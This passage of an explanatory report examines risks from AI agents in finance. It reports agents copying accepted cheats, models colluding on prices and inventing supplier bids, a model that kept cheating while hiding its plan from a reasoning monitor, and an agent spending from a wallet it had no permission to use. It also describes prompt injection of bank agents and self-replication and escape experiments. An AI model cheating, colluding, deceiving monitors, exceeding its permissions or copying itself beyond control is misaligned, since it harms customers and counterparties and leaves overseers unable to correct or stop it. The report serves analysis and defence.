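Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw them in the record still cheated.

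Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Three rounds after the first cheat, 30% of agents were cheating, but only 12% were when honest agents had posted warnings. In smaller teams, warnings worked better if they came before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that nobody had marked, while 82% copied one that the system had already accepted.

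The habit also carried over to new work. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of the others. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39%.

Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid warns against making too much of this difference between the models, since in another study an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

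A bank can easily create the same conditions. Suppose its agents have to make two sets of accounts agree by the end of each day, and one agent invents an entry to remove a mismatch. If the automatic check accepts the false entry and the other agents can read it, it becomes an example for them to follow. Vaid's results suggest using checks that the agents cannot see, and accepting the work only after it passes them.

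### How prices stay high without an agreement

The coffee roasters made their deals in messages that anyone could later read. Agents can also keep prices high without communicating, which economists call tacit collusion.

Two shops that sell the same product might each earn $100 a day at the competitive price and $150 a day if both charge more. A shop that undercuts the higher price earns $220 on the first day, because it takes most of the customers. When the rival notices, it cuts its own price, and both go back to earning $100 a day. If that lasts three days before prices rise again, the shop that undercut its rival has gained $70 on the first day and lost $150 over the next three.

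A pricing program can learn to keep prices high by trial and error. When it cuts its price, its profits jump and then fall, so it tries cuts less often. A competitor's program learns the same thing, and the price stays high. Nobody proposes this arrangement, and neither program needs any concept of a cartel. Fast reactions make the high price more stable, because undercutting gains very little when a rival matches the cut within minutes.

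This kind of learning is well established in simulations. *Institutional AI* (2026) reviews research in which simple learning programs came to set prices above the competitive level without communicating, although the result depended on timing and on what each program could observe. It also cites evidence from 2016 that automatic repricing was already widespread on Amazon's marketplace.

Language models can reach prices above the competitive level without a long period of trial and error. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over many rounds. Each agent saw past prices and its own results, and was told to maximise its firm's long-run profit. The agents could not talk to each other and their instructions did not mention collusion, but their prices still settled above the competitive level.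 Small, seemingly harmless changes to the instructions affected how far above that level prices settled. The researchers traced part of the effect to the agents' concern about starting a price war. An agent's owner could therefore unintentionally raise prices for customers by the way they word its instructions.

Researchers have since found other forms of it. *Institutional AI* describes firms run by language models that divided up products among themselves, again without communicating directly, so that each faced less competition. It also describes a form of collusion in which a shopping platform and its sellers separately learn to exploit the biases of customers' AI shopping agents, so customers pay too much even though the sellers haven't coordinated with each other.

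Some newer models collude openly when they have the chance. Andon Labs, a company that tests agents by letting them run simulated businesses, reported in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of an internal simulation. In *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs describes this as a step back from Claude Opus 4.8, which had largely dropped such tactics. Claude Opus 5 later made a record profit in a simulated vending-machine business while inventing supplier bids and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

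Shoppers also worry about one seller charging people different amounts for the same thing, but unlike collusion to raise prices, this requires no coordination between rivals. Fortune (2025) reported that the grocery delivery company Instacart ended such a programme after Consumer Reports found nearly 75% of the groceries in its experiment on sale at more than one price.

### Collusion in securities trading

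In a securities market, traders collude by trading less than they would if they were competing. Suppose two traders know that a share priced at $100 is worth $112, and that each 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by $1. Suppose also, for simplicity, that they pay the final price for all their shares.

| First trader buys | Second trader buys | Final price | First trader's profit | Second trader's profit |
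|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 4,000 | $108 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | $106 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| 4,500 | 3,000 | $107.50 | $20,250 | $13,500 |

The first row shows the competitive outcome, in which neither trader can gain by changing only its own order. Both do better if they buy 3,000 shares each, but then either could earn an extra $2,250 by buying more. If the other responds by trading competitively for the next two rounds, the trader that bought more loses $2,000 in each, which outweighs its gain. When both buy 3,000, the investors who sell to them get $106 for a share worth $112, instead of the $108 they would get under competition.

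*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) models such a market in theory and then simulates it with trading programs that learn from rewards. The programs earned more than they would have under competition, without agreement, communication or intent, and prices reflected less of what the informed traders knew. In one of the two mechanisms the paper describes, the programs monitor the price and trade aggressively for a while if it moves more than expected, as in the example.

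The other mechanism is a shared learning error rather than punishment. A program tries a large order, loses money because of random trading by others, and gives up on large orders too soon. Programs that learn in the same way make the same mistake, so they all trade too cautiously and all profit. This mechanism can survive in a noisy market, where it is hard to infer a rival's actions from price movements. It is also harder to police, since no program is reacting to another.

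Dou and colleagues studied collusion among reinforcement-learning programs in a simulation. Their work does not show that language-model agents would also collude, or that such collusion is happening in real markets.

### The problem of intent

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, thinks "collusion" is the wrong word for this. Colluding means having a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues say there was none. Brown's objection is partly about vocabulary, but US antitrust law makes nearly the same distinction. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Rivals who merely watch each other and charge the same high price do not violate it, even if they overcharge customers for years, as the two shops above could.

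Market-abuse law has a similar gap. Under Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud and insider trading, the authorities have to show intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness. US futures law defines spoofing as placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone can trade against it. If an agent learns to move the price in its favour by placing and cancelling orders, other traders suffer the same harm, but there may be no person who intended it. In Apollo's scenario, prosecutors would look for someone who knew about the tip, and they might not find anyone if only the agent had read it.

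The coffee agents openly explained their scheme in writing, but *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) warns that an agent's stated reasons can misrepresent why it acted. Training can make this worse. Vaid cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which developers penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. Under strong pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down the plan.

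Shkolnikov raises a deeper difficulty, which is that an agent's behaviour can look like deceit without having any purpose behind it. If a program flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it, it will trade and deny it a quarter of the time. To establish something like intent, an investigator would have to show that the agent is more likely to lie when lying is useful. Researchers can test for that in a laboratory by running the same model many times, but a court usually has only one trade and one report to examine.

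The gap is narrower when agents talk to each other. One coffee roaster accepted the other's terms in a message that began with "Agreed", and a court might well treat such an exchange as an agreement between the two firms. The court would still have to decide whether a program can commit its owner to a conspiracy the owner knew nothing about.

### Judging the outcome, or the employer

One proposal is to judge an agent by its effect on the market rather than by intent. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation already partly does this. It covers trades that give, or are likely to give, misleading signals about price, whatever the trader intended, though a trader can defend them by showing legitimate reasons and an accepted market practice. For consumer prices, the economist Joseph Harrington proposed in 2018 that the law should ban certain kinds of pricing algorithms, which authorities could identify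 by testing how they respond to a rival's price.

The main objection to an outcome test is that nobody can observe the competitive price. Petrol may be expensive because two stations are colluding or because the price of crude oil is high. A large, legitimate order can also move a market and mislead other traders, so a rule based on effects alone would catch firms that have done nothing wrong. Testing the algorithm avoids some of these problems, since investigators can feed it a price cut and watch for retaliation. Such tests work less well on a language-model agent, which may respond differently each time, and they would miss Dou and colleagues' second mechanism.

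The other proposal is to hold the firm to the same standard as if a human employee had done the same thing. US companies are generally liable for what employees do within their jobs and at least partly for the company's benefit, even when the employees disobey instructions. European supervisors already lean toward this approach. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, holds a trading firm fully responsible for algorithms it obtains from others, according to *AI Agent Observability in Finance*. The proposal is attractive because the firm chooses the model, writes the instructions and keeps the profit.

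This standard still leaves the problem of intent. When a company is liable for an employee's fraud, the employee must have had criminal intent. Courts would have to pretend that the agent had such intent, or make the firm liable whenever the agent does something that would be a crime for a person. Firms would object that the second option punishes them for behaviour they could not have foreseen, perhaps after the supplier changed the model without telling them. Senator Warner's idea of a duty of loyalty would not solve the problem either, because an agent that is perfectly loyal to its principal may still cheat everybody else, as most of the models in Rivasseau's test did.

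Courts and regulators could avoid deciding what went on inside the agent by asking whether the firm took reasonable care. Negligence is already enough to breach some US securities rules, although most of the serious offences require more. The experiments also make it harder for a firm to say it could not have known that its agent might cheat. Cheating rates for many models are public, and in the coffee simulation a single sentence stopped the inflated trades. A firm would struggle to call the result an accident if it picked a model with a 50% cheating rate, set a target that could not be met honestly and told the agent that the choice of method was its own.

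## Could AI-run attacks or a hijacked agent stop payments?

Unlike an agent that inflates its firm's revenue, an outside attacker may want to stop the business from running altogether. Payment systems are among the most damaging targets for such an attack. Most large US payments pass through a single system, so a failure there could affect nearly every business in the country.

### Why so much depends on Fedwire

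The Federal Reserve operates the Fedwire Funds Service, which moves money between the accounts that banks hold at the Fed. Each transfer is immediate and final. In the first quarter of 2026, Fedwire carried more than 54 million transfers worth over $283 trillion, or about 887,000 a day, according to *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (Mueller, 2026). The daily value was roughly $4.6 trillion, which means Fedwire moves the equivalent of a year's US economic output in about seven working days.

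Banks and large companies depend on wire transfers, though few households send them. In 2022, wires made up 90% of the combined value of wire, cheque and ACH payments at the 100 largest US deposit-taking institutions, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *New Fed Data*. ACH is the batch network that carries most wages and many bills.

Fedwire is close to being a single point of failure, a component that stops everything else when it fails, because the private alternatives lack the capacity to replace it, as Mueller reports. The main alternative, CHIPS, handles large payments between banks, but its members pay money in each morning and take it out each evening through Fedwire, so a long Fedwire outage would stop CHIPS too. FedNow, the Fed's instant-payment service, settled about $3.0 billion a day in early 2026 (Federal Reserve, *FedNow*, 2026), less than a thousandth of Fedwire's daily value.

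The Fed's backup sites protect Fedwire against a fire or a power cut, but they would help less if an attacker had altered software or data that all the sites share. Fedwire has also failed without an attack. In February 2021, a maintenance error at the Fed took it and several other services down for a few hours. The Fed extended its deadlines, banks caught up, and most people never noticed.

### An outage, hour by hour

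Suppose Fedwire stops at 10 a.m. on a Tuesday, and nobody knows why or for how long. The table gives a plausible sequence of events, though their order is more certain than their timing.

| Time since the stop | Banks | Companies and households |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | Payments queue, and banks are unsure which of the last ones settled | House sales that need a wire that morning have to wait |
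| By evening | Many banks lack money they expected, and some borrow from the Fed | Suppliers go unpaid, and firms that lend cash overnight do not get it back |
| Day 2 | Banks hold on to cash in case the outage lasts | Employers that wire wages to a payroll company miss the deadline |
| Days 3 to 5 | Banks ration credit and deal with worried customers | Some staff go unpaid, and shops still accept cards but wait for the money |
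| Second week | Weaker banks may face runs | Small firms with little cash cannot restock or pay rent |

The disruption spreads because banks pay each other with money they receive the same day. For example, a bank might start the day with $2 billion at the Fed, owe $10 billion and expect to receive $9 billion. If nothing comes in, it can pay only $2 billion, even once its own connection works again. The banks waiting for the other $8 billion are then short of money for their own payments.

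An attack on one large bank could therefore do some of the same damage. In November 1985, a software fault prevented the Bank of New York from delivering government bonds it had already paid for, so the bank had to borrow more than $20 billion from the Fed overnight. Such a loan covers a cash shortage, but the bank still has to repair the software.

Wages and card payments would continue at first because they use other networks. If the attack also hit ACH, many workers would not be paid on the first payday after the attack.

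### Flaws that AI finds faster than banks can fix them

Banks run on a lot of software, some of it decades old, and any of it may contain a flaw that lets an intruder in. In the American Fintech Council's *Joint Trade Association Letter on AI-Driven Cybersecurity Risk* (2026), ten trade associations wrote that leading AI models can now do in weeks what took a year of manual penetration testing, in which experts try to break into a system to find its flaws. They added that attackers can exploit a new flaw within minutes of its disclosure.

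Banks cannot make repairs at that speed. They have to test each fix, since a faulty one could itself stop payments. Suppose a bank can test and install fixes for 40 serious flaws a week. It keeps up if it learns of 30 new ones a week, but if AI raises that number to 60, the backlog grows by 20 a week and passes 1,000 within a year.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, turned this into a political issue. Anthropic initially gave the model only to a small group of organisations so they could secure critical software before any wider release. In a June letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren cited reports that Mythos could find and exploit hidden flaws in the software that runs banks, power grids and governments. She also noted that Anthropic expected other organisations to have similar models within 18 months.

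Banks warned the government that such models could expose the Fed's payment systems, Mueller reports, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the heads of the largest banks in April to discuss Mythos. Warren and Mueller describe what the model could do, but neither describes a successful attack on Fedwire or a bank.

AI has already sped up real attacks elsewhere. The South Korean lawyer 이 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까*, cites a case that Google disclosed in September. An attacker who had broken into a cloud system used AI to plan, build and run a mass theft of login details in under six hours. A bank whose security team meets every morning might not learn of such an attack until it was over.

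### A bank's own agent in an outsider's hands

An attacker who takes over a bank's agent may not need a flaw in the bank's other software, because the agent already has access to it. One way to take over an agent is prompt injection, as in the earlier example of the invoice with hidden text.

Ordinary programs usually keep instructions and data apart, but a language model receives both as text and has to tell them apart. Developers train models to resist instructions planted in the data, which makes attacks fail more often but cannot guarantee that the next one will. An outsider can also steal the login of an employee who is allowed to instruct the agent. In either case, the bank's systems treat the request as coming from an authorised user. 이 points out that a valid login does not prove that the company wanted the task done.

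Stopping payments could be easier than stealing them, since the attacker does not need an account to receive the money. If a bank's agent screens payments for fraud, an attacker might get it to hold all of them. If an agent corrects account records, false corrections could force the bank to stop payments while it finds out which records are right.

How much harm a hijacked agent can do depends on its permissions. Few firms in the UK survey used agents for payments, so most banks today probably have no agent that could stop their payments. One recommendation is to separate permission to read from permission to change, and permission to draft from permission to send. The company should enforce these limits in its systems, not just tell the agent to ignore outsiders, so that an attacker who fools the agent doesn't gain much.

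### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, in what may be the largest theft ever. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) gives the company's account. In June, an employee on the team that builds Binance's wallets, which hold its cryptocurrency, downloaded a tool the hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the hackers could already see who worked on the wallets. In September, a second engineer downloaded malicious code after interviewing for a job at a fictitious company.

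On 20 October, the hackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of two wallet developers' computers. The newspaper gives no details of what the tool did. It may have been an agent that took actions for the hackers, or a chatbot that answered their questions.

Nine days later, the hackers removed 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP in four minutes. Binance suspended withdrawals, but the hackers kept the permissions they had obtained, and staff had to work out how to revoke them during the attack. The last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first. Efforts to stop the theft froze about $2.85 billion, and Binance has said it is repaying its customers. The FBI and the Secret Service blame a North Korean group called TraderTraitor (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). North Korea denies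 the accusation.

Experts disagree about how much AI mattered in the Binance hack. Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element was the use of the victim's AI. Fake recruiters, malicious files and reused passwords are old methods, and Segal says none of them required an AI model. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, put more weight on the attackers' use of AI, saying that "AI is just making hacking so much easier now", quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026).

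Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, found no evidence that AI agents carried out the theft, but thought its speed suggested that the hackers had used AI to improve their methods. Speed is weak evidence of this, because ordinary scripts are fast too. Greig reports that the thieves later moved the money to a new wallet every 25 seconds, which Tom Robinson of the blockchain analysis firm Elliptic said was probably automation under human oversight, not an AI agent. The FBI also blames TraderTraitor for taking $1.4 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in 2025.

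Segal's view fits the known facts best, though AI may still have helped in ways that are hard to detect. Security experts believe North Korean hackers use it to research targets and deceive people (Constantin, 2026, *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*).

Binance stopped customers from withdrawing money to contain the damage from the theft, and did not fully reopen deposits and withdrawals until 1 November. A bank that found an intruder in its payment software might also have to disconnect itself, and other banks might cut their links to it as a precaution. In the Dubai Financial Services Authority's *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), Bryan Zhang, whose research initiative worked on the paper, warns that defensive actions that each protect one institution can together worsen the disruption.

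### When many banks share a supplier

Payments could also stop without an attack on any bank. Federal Reserve staff found in a 2025 paper, quoted in Warren's letter, that nearly all major financial institutions share many critical cloud and cybersecurity services. In July 2024, a faulty update from one security company, CrowdStrike, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide, including some at banks.

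Payment software is concentrated too. Volante Technologies says its customers process more than $1.4 trillion a day over Fedwire, about 30% of the total, according to FF News' *Volante Technologies Processes $1.4 Trillion in Daily Fedwire Transactions*. This is the company's own figure, and some of those customers may have other ways to send payments. But a serious fault in Volante's software could affect many banks even if Fedwire was working normally.

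A bank may not know that it shares a supplier with its rivals. Zhang points out that firms with different direct suppliers may all depend on the same infrastructure, AI models or identity services further down the chain. For example, two banks might buy agents from different companies and find during an outage that both run on the same model in the same data centre. EU and UK law lets regulators oversee the most important suppliers directly, but a bank still needs a way to operate without those suppliers.

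A model can also become unavailable for political reasons. Mueller reports that Mythos and its consumer equivalent, Fable, were offline in June 2026 after the Commerce Department imposed export controls, and that Anthropic was negotiating with the government to restore them. A bank that used such a model to process payments would have needed a substitute or enough trained staff to do the work by hand. Anthropic has since released newer versions of Fable, but any bank could still face the same problem.

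### Early access, backup routes and recovery

Giving defenders early access to a powerful model lets them look for flaws before attackers have a similar tool. Anthropic did this with Mythos, but the advantage is temporary if its 18-month estimate is right. Early access also favours the large organisations that receive it. A small bank benefits only if its software suppliers are included or someone passes on the findings, and even then someone still has to install the fixes.

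Sharing information spreads the benefit more widely. The trade associations in the American Fintech Council letter want more investment in the CVE system, a public catalogue of known software flaws. They also want the renewal of a 2015 law that helps companies share information about threats. An executive order has put the Treasury in charge of a new cyber clearinghouse. Warren favours programmes that invite outsiders to report flaws, and cites one at the Department of Defense that found more than 2,100. But publishing a flaw also reveals it to attackers, so researchers usually tell the software's maker first and wait for a fix before publishing. Waiting is harder to justify if attackers are likely to find the same flaw themselves using AI.

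Backup payment routes would help in an outage, whatever its cause. Banks, the Treasury and the Fed have worked on alternatives to Fedwire for years, according to Mueller. A backup could be useful even if it carried much less than $4.6 trillion a day, by handling the payments that would do most harm if they were late, such as wages and payments owed to clearing houses, which guarantee trades between other firms. The authorities would need to agree beforehand which payments go first, since every bank will consider its own urgent. The backup also needs separate software and suppliers, or the same fault could stop both systems.

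Restarting the main system safely takes more than switching it back on. Zhang says the goal should be "trusted recovery", in which a firm restores its service and can also rely on its records and its users' identities. Suppose a bank sent 3,000 payments just before it went down and can't tell which went through. If it resends them all, some suppliers will get paid twice, and because Fedwire transfers are final, the bank will have to ask for the money back. If it resends none, some suppliers may get nothing. The bank needs a record that the attacker could not have altered, which is why the trade associations recommend isolated backup copies.

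Firms also need to practise their recovery plans. Binance had to invent part of its response while hackers were still moving money, and the hackers had destroyed some of the evidence. A rehearsal might have shown that suspending withdrawals would not stop every transfer. For a bank, a realistic test would include restoring its records from the isolated copy and making its most urgent payments by the backup route, with its AI agents switched off.

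### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

Defenders may have the advantage because they can use the same models as attackers and have better information. A software company can search its own code for flaws before releasing it, while an outsider often has to work without the code. A single fix can also protect every customer who installs it. The trade associations in the American Fintech Council letter expect AI to make digital systems more secure in the medium and long term.

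Attackers, however, need only one flaw that a bank has missed or has not yet fixed. Unlike banks, they don't have to test their changes, keep old systems running or avoid interrupting wage payments. They can also deceive staff instead of attacking the software, as the Binance hackers did, and software patches can't prevent that. Roberts argues that crypto companies tend to have excellent security, so if hackers can rob Binance, they can also find targets among banks.

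The two views are partly about different periods. The trade associations are optimistic about the long term but call for immediate action, because attackers can use a new model on the day they get it, while a bank may need months to fix the flaws it finds. For banks, the balance between attackers and defenders therefore depends more on how fast they can install fixes than on how many flaws AI can find. AI can help write and test those fixes, but the oldest payment systems will probably benefit last, because few people understand them well enough to approve a change.

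## Can an agent earn and spend money without a responsible owner?

After the theft from Binance in October 2026, the FBI could blame a known group. But if an agent had its own money and no owner, a victim might find nobody to sue. No bank would knowingly open an account for such an agent, but the agent could create a cryptocurrency wallet for itself.

### Why a wallet needs no name

US banks must collect a new customer's name, address, date of birth and identification number, and verify the customer's identity. An agent has no legal identity, so it can use a bank account only if a person or company has opened it. If the agent misbehaves, the bank knows who owns the account and can block it.

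A wallet starts with a private key, which is a very long random number. Any computer can generate one in a fraction of a second and calculate a matching address, which works like an account number. To make a payment, the holder signs a message with the key. The computers that maintain the blockchain, a shared public record of payments, check that the signature matches the address and that the address holds enough money. They don't check who signed or whether the signer is a person.

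*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) argues that agents with access to cryptocurrency could cause harm in ways that ordinary money does not allow. For example, they could act anonymously or use smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that make payments automatically.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) rejects the claim, made by some crypto companies, that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. The survey comes from the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a research group with members at Cornell Tech, Yale and other universities. A wallet lets an agent pay without human approval, but ordinary payment software can do that too, and whoever runs the agent's server can still switch the agent off.

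Many supposedly autonomous crypto agents may not trade by themselves. Another IC3 study covered more than 1,900 projects and found no clear evidence of autonomous trading on most AI-agent platforms, according to The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence of Autonomous*. The platforms' tokens had a combined value of over $3 billion.

### Earning enough to keep running

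To keep running unsupervised, an agent would need an income, a way to pay, computing power and access to a model. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of independence. At level one, a sponsor pays the agent's bills and can shut it down by cancelling its logins. At level two, the agent pays its own bills but still depends on one host. A level-three agent can copy itself to new hosts, and a level-four agent can also change its own methods when platforms change their rules. Qu and colleagues say no fully independent agent exists yet.

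An agent reaches the second level when its expected revenue covers the cost of its model, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. So far, agents have mostly fallen well short. In September, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) described seven agents that each received $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours, they earned nothing and together spent about $2,800 on model use and $360 on other things. Each would have needed to earn about $150 a day to break even.

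Newer models did little better in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and all 15 lost money in 77 hours. One that sold funeral programmes made two sales and lost $503. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing. It still had the smallest average loss, $89, because it spent little.

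Few human businesses make a profit in their first three days either, and the rules banned unsolicited sales messages. But Andon Labs supplied the bank accounts and debit cards, which an agent without an owner would lack. In a longer trial, an AI-run café in Stockholm also spent more than it earned. It took in $5,700 in its first few weeks and spent more than $16,000, including setup costs and 3,000 rubber gloves (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*).

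An agent doing narrow, cheap work might need much less. Qu and colleagues cite one agent that reportedly earned about $200 in a week from blog posts, and a different system that costs about $1 an hour, or $168 a week, to run. These figures suggest that a small income could cover an agent's running costs, but the $200 figure comes from a LinkedIn post, and nobody has shown a single agent with both that income and those costs.

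An agent might also make its money dishonestly. In the Bottleneck Labs test, the model Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work it had not done. The researchers voided the invoices immediately. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent seeking steady revenue may drift into illegal business because it pays better, even if the agent's creator meant no harm.

### Paying for servers and making copies

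Paying is the easiest part. Developers are building systems such as x402, which lets a program pay a website when requesting data or a service. Most of these payments use stablecoins, crypto tokens designed to hold the value of a dollar. Some cloud companies and model services already accept cryptocurrency. Agents can also spend money that isn't theirs. In June, an OpenAI research model spent nearly worthless test currency from a wallet it had no permission to use, according to *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026).

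An agent can use a model through a company such as OpenAI, but the company may cut it off. It can also run a model that anyone can download, if it has a powerful enough computer. The hardest part is moving to a new computer without help. In 2025, UK AISI tested five models on the steps involved and found that the models could complete many of the steps but did not pose a credible threat of replicating themselves. Allen and colleagues note that identity checks were a particular obstacle. In another 2025 study, models copied themselves, but only on the same machine. An October review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), compared the two studies and called the evidence speculative and conflicting.

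Anthropic's more recent experiments suggest the gap is closing. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process in simplified tests. Smaller models, which could run on cheap devices such as television boxes, managed many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. If small models keep improving at the same rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026.

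The researchers simplified the experiments by removing some security steps, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). Critics also argue that the experiments did not show self-replication because the controlling model ran elsewhere, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026).

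If an agent could spread across hijacked devices, it would not have to pay for computing power and might not need an income. The failure of businesses run by agents is therefore only partly reassuring. Such an agent would survive if it made copies faster than people removed them. Suppose there are 100 copies and each makes a new one every ten days on average. Defenders would have to remove more than ten a day to reduce the total, and more than 20 a day once there were 200 copies. Zhou and Freeman think the number of copies might take days to double, which would give defenders some time, but there would be no central server to shut down.

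### The IC3 warning

Allen and colleagues use the term "unstoppable autonomous agents" for AI agents that nobody can shut down. Someone might release one on purpose, or an agent built to provide a service might escape its restrictions and copy itself. Either kind of agent could harm people even without a malicious goal. Money and continued operation are useful for almost any goal, so an agent might seek both, even if its creator asked only for a profitable newsletter.

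The IC3 survey came out in June (University of Bern, 2026), and its August revision considered replication onto outside computers to be out of reach. The Anthropic experiments make that judgement less certain, though they do not show an agent surviving in the real world. The survey does not estimate how likely such an agent is, and concludes that the combination of AI and crypto is still at an early stage.

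Developers have already had trouble containing their own models. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, raised these incidents in an August letter to Bessent, which his office published as *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026).

Crypto users often rely on reputation to decide whom to trust, but an agent gets a bad reputation only after it has harmed someone, and nobody can reverse the payment. Allen and colleagues therefore suggest building limits into the blockchain software, such as a cap on spending or an automatic suspension when an agent suddenly spends much faster than usual. If a smart contract holds the money and enforces a $100 daily cap, an outsider who hijacks the agent cannot raise the cap by manipulating the model. The cap would help a careful owner,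 but somebody who wants to release an unstoppable agent won't install one.

### When agents trade with each other

An agent without an owner could become a bigger problem if other businesses depended on it. Suppose a shipping company's agent buys weather forecasts from a second agent, which buys its data from a third. If the third agent stops working, the shipping company may not know why its forecasts have stopped. If that agent has no owner, nobody has a duty to repair it, refund prepayments or warn other customers.

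In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, expect a large economy of this kind to develop by default. In one of their examples, two people's agents try to book the same holiday accommodation. One agent gives way in return for a payment, which it can then spend on something its user wants more. The researchers worry that people with better agents will get better deals, and that a crash among fast-trading agents could spread to the human economy.

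Tomašev and colleagues propose designing some separation between agents' markets and the ordinary economy. They call the agents' markets a sandbox economy, and its "permeability" is how easily events inside and outside it affect each other. Agents could pay each other in a special currency, with rules and some human oversight when anyone exchanges it for ordinary money. A crash in the sandbox would then reach the ordinary economy more slowly. The researchers say complete separation would make the sandbox useless, because agents need to buy and sell things that people want.

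Suppose agents trade in credits, and businesses can together exchange at most $10 million worth of credits for dollars each day. If confidence in the credits collapses, the limit gives regulators time to respond. But a company whose agents have earned $50 million in credits will want to count them as an asset, and a bank may accept them as security for a loan. If the credits lose half their value, the bank has $25 million less security, even if nobody has exchanged any credits for dollars. The limit would also encourage people to sell credits privately at a discount, as they do with national currencies under exchange controls.

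Competition would weaken the separation further. A business that lets its agents accept dollars directly will take customers from one that insists on credits, while everyone shares the risk of a crash. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this as a collective action problem, in which no company can maintain the separation alone. Agent payments already rely heavily on dollar stablecoins, so regulators would have to remove a connection that businesses find useful.

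A special currency for agents could probably be kept separate from ordinary money inside a single company or platform, where one operator sets the rules and can ban agents that break them. Keeping it separate across the whole economy would require a law covering banks and exchanges, and even then limits on borrowing against credits might do more good.

### Who could stop an agent without an owner?

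An agent that cannot be shut down by its creator may still depend on companies that can refuse to serve it.

| Who can act | What they can stop | What they cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Stablecoin issuers | Use of their own tokens at a known address | Payments in Bitcoin, or in tokens the agent bought before the freeze |
| Exchanges | Sales of crypto for dollars through their accounts | Payments directly between wallets |
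| Cloud providers | Agents on their own servers | Copies on other companies' servers or on hijacked devices |
| Model providers | Use of models that run only on their servers | Use of models that people have already downloaded |

Allen and colleagues report that the two largest stablecoin issuers, Circle and Tether, already freeze tokens when authorities enforcing sanctions ask them to. Freezing is a powerful tool against an agent that keeps all its money in one stablecoin, but the issuer has to know the address and act before the money moves. After the Binance theft, efforts to stop the thieves froze less than half of the stolen money, even though the victim knew about the theft while it was happening. An agent that sends small false invoices might go unnoticed for months.

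Exchanges matter most for turning crypto into ordinary money. US rules for money transmitters apply mainly at that point, so an agent that earns crypto and spends it on servers might never encounter them. Criminals already get around the stricter exchanges. The Senate Banking Committee's *National Security Advisory* describes networks that combine cash pickups, private wallets, swaps between blockchains and high-risk exchanges.

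Shutting down an agent's server can stop it sooner than freezing its money. Suppose an agent holds stablecoins and has paid for its server for the next 30 days. If the issuer freezes the stablecoins, the agent can keep working for those 30 days and collect new income at a new address. If the cloud provider shuts down the server, the agent stops immediately, unless a copy elsewhere has the same private key and can move the money. The authorities would therefore want to do both at once. The blockchain may help them find the server, because it publicly records the agent's payment to the cloud provider, which can look up the server the payment was for.

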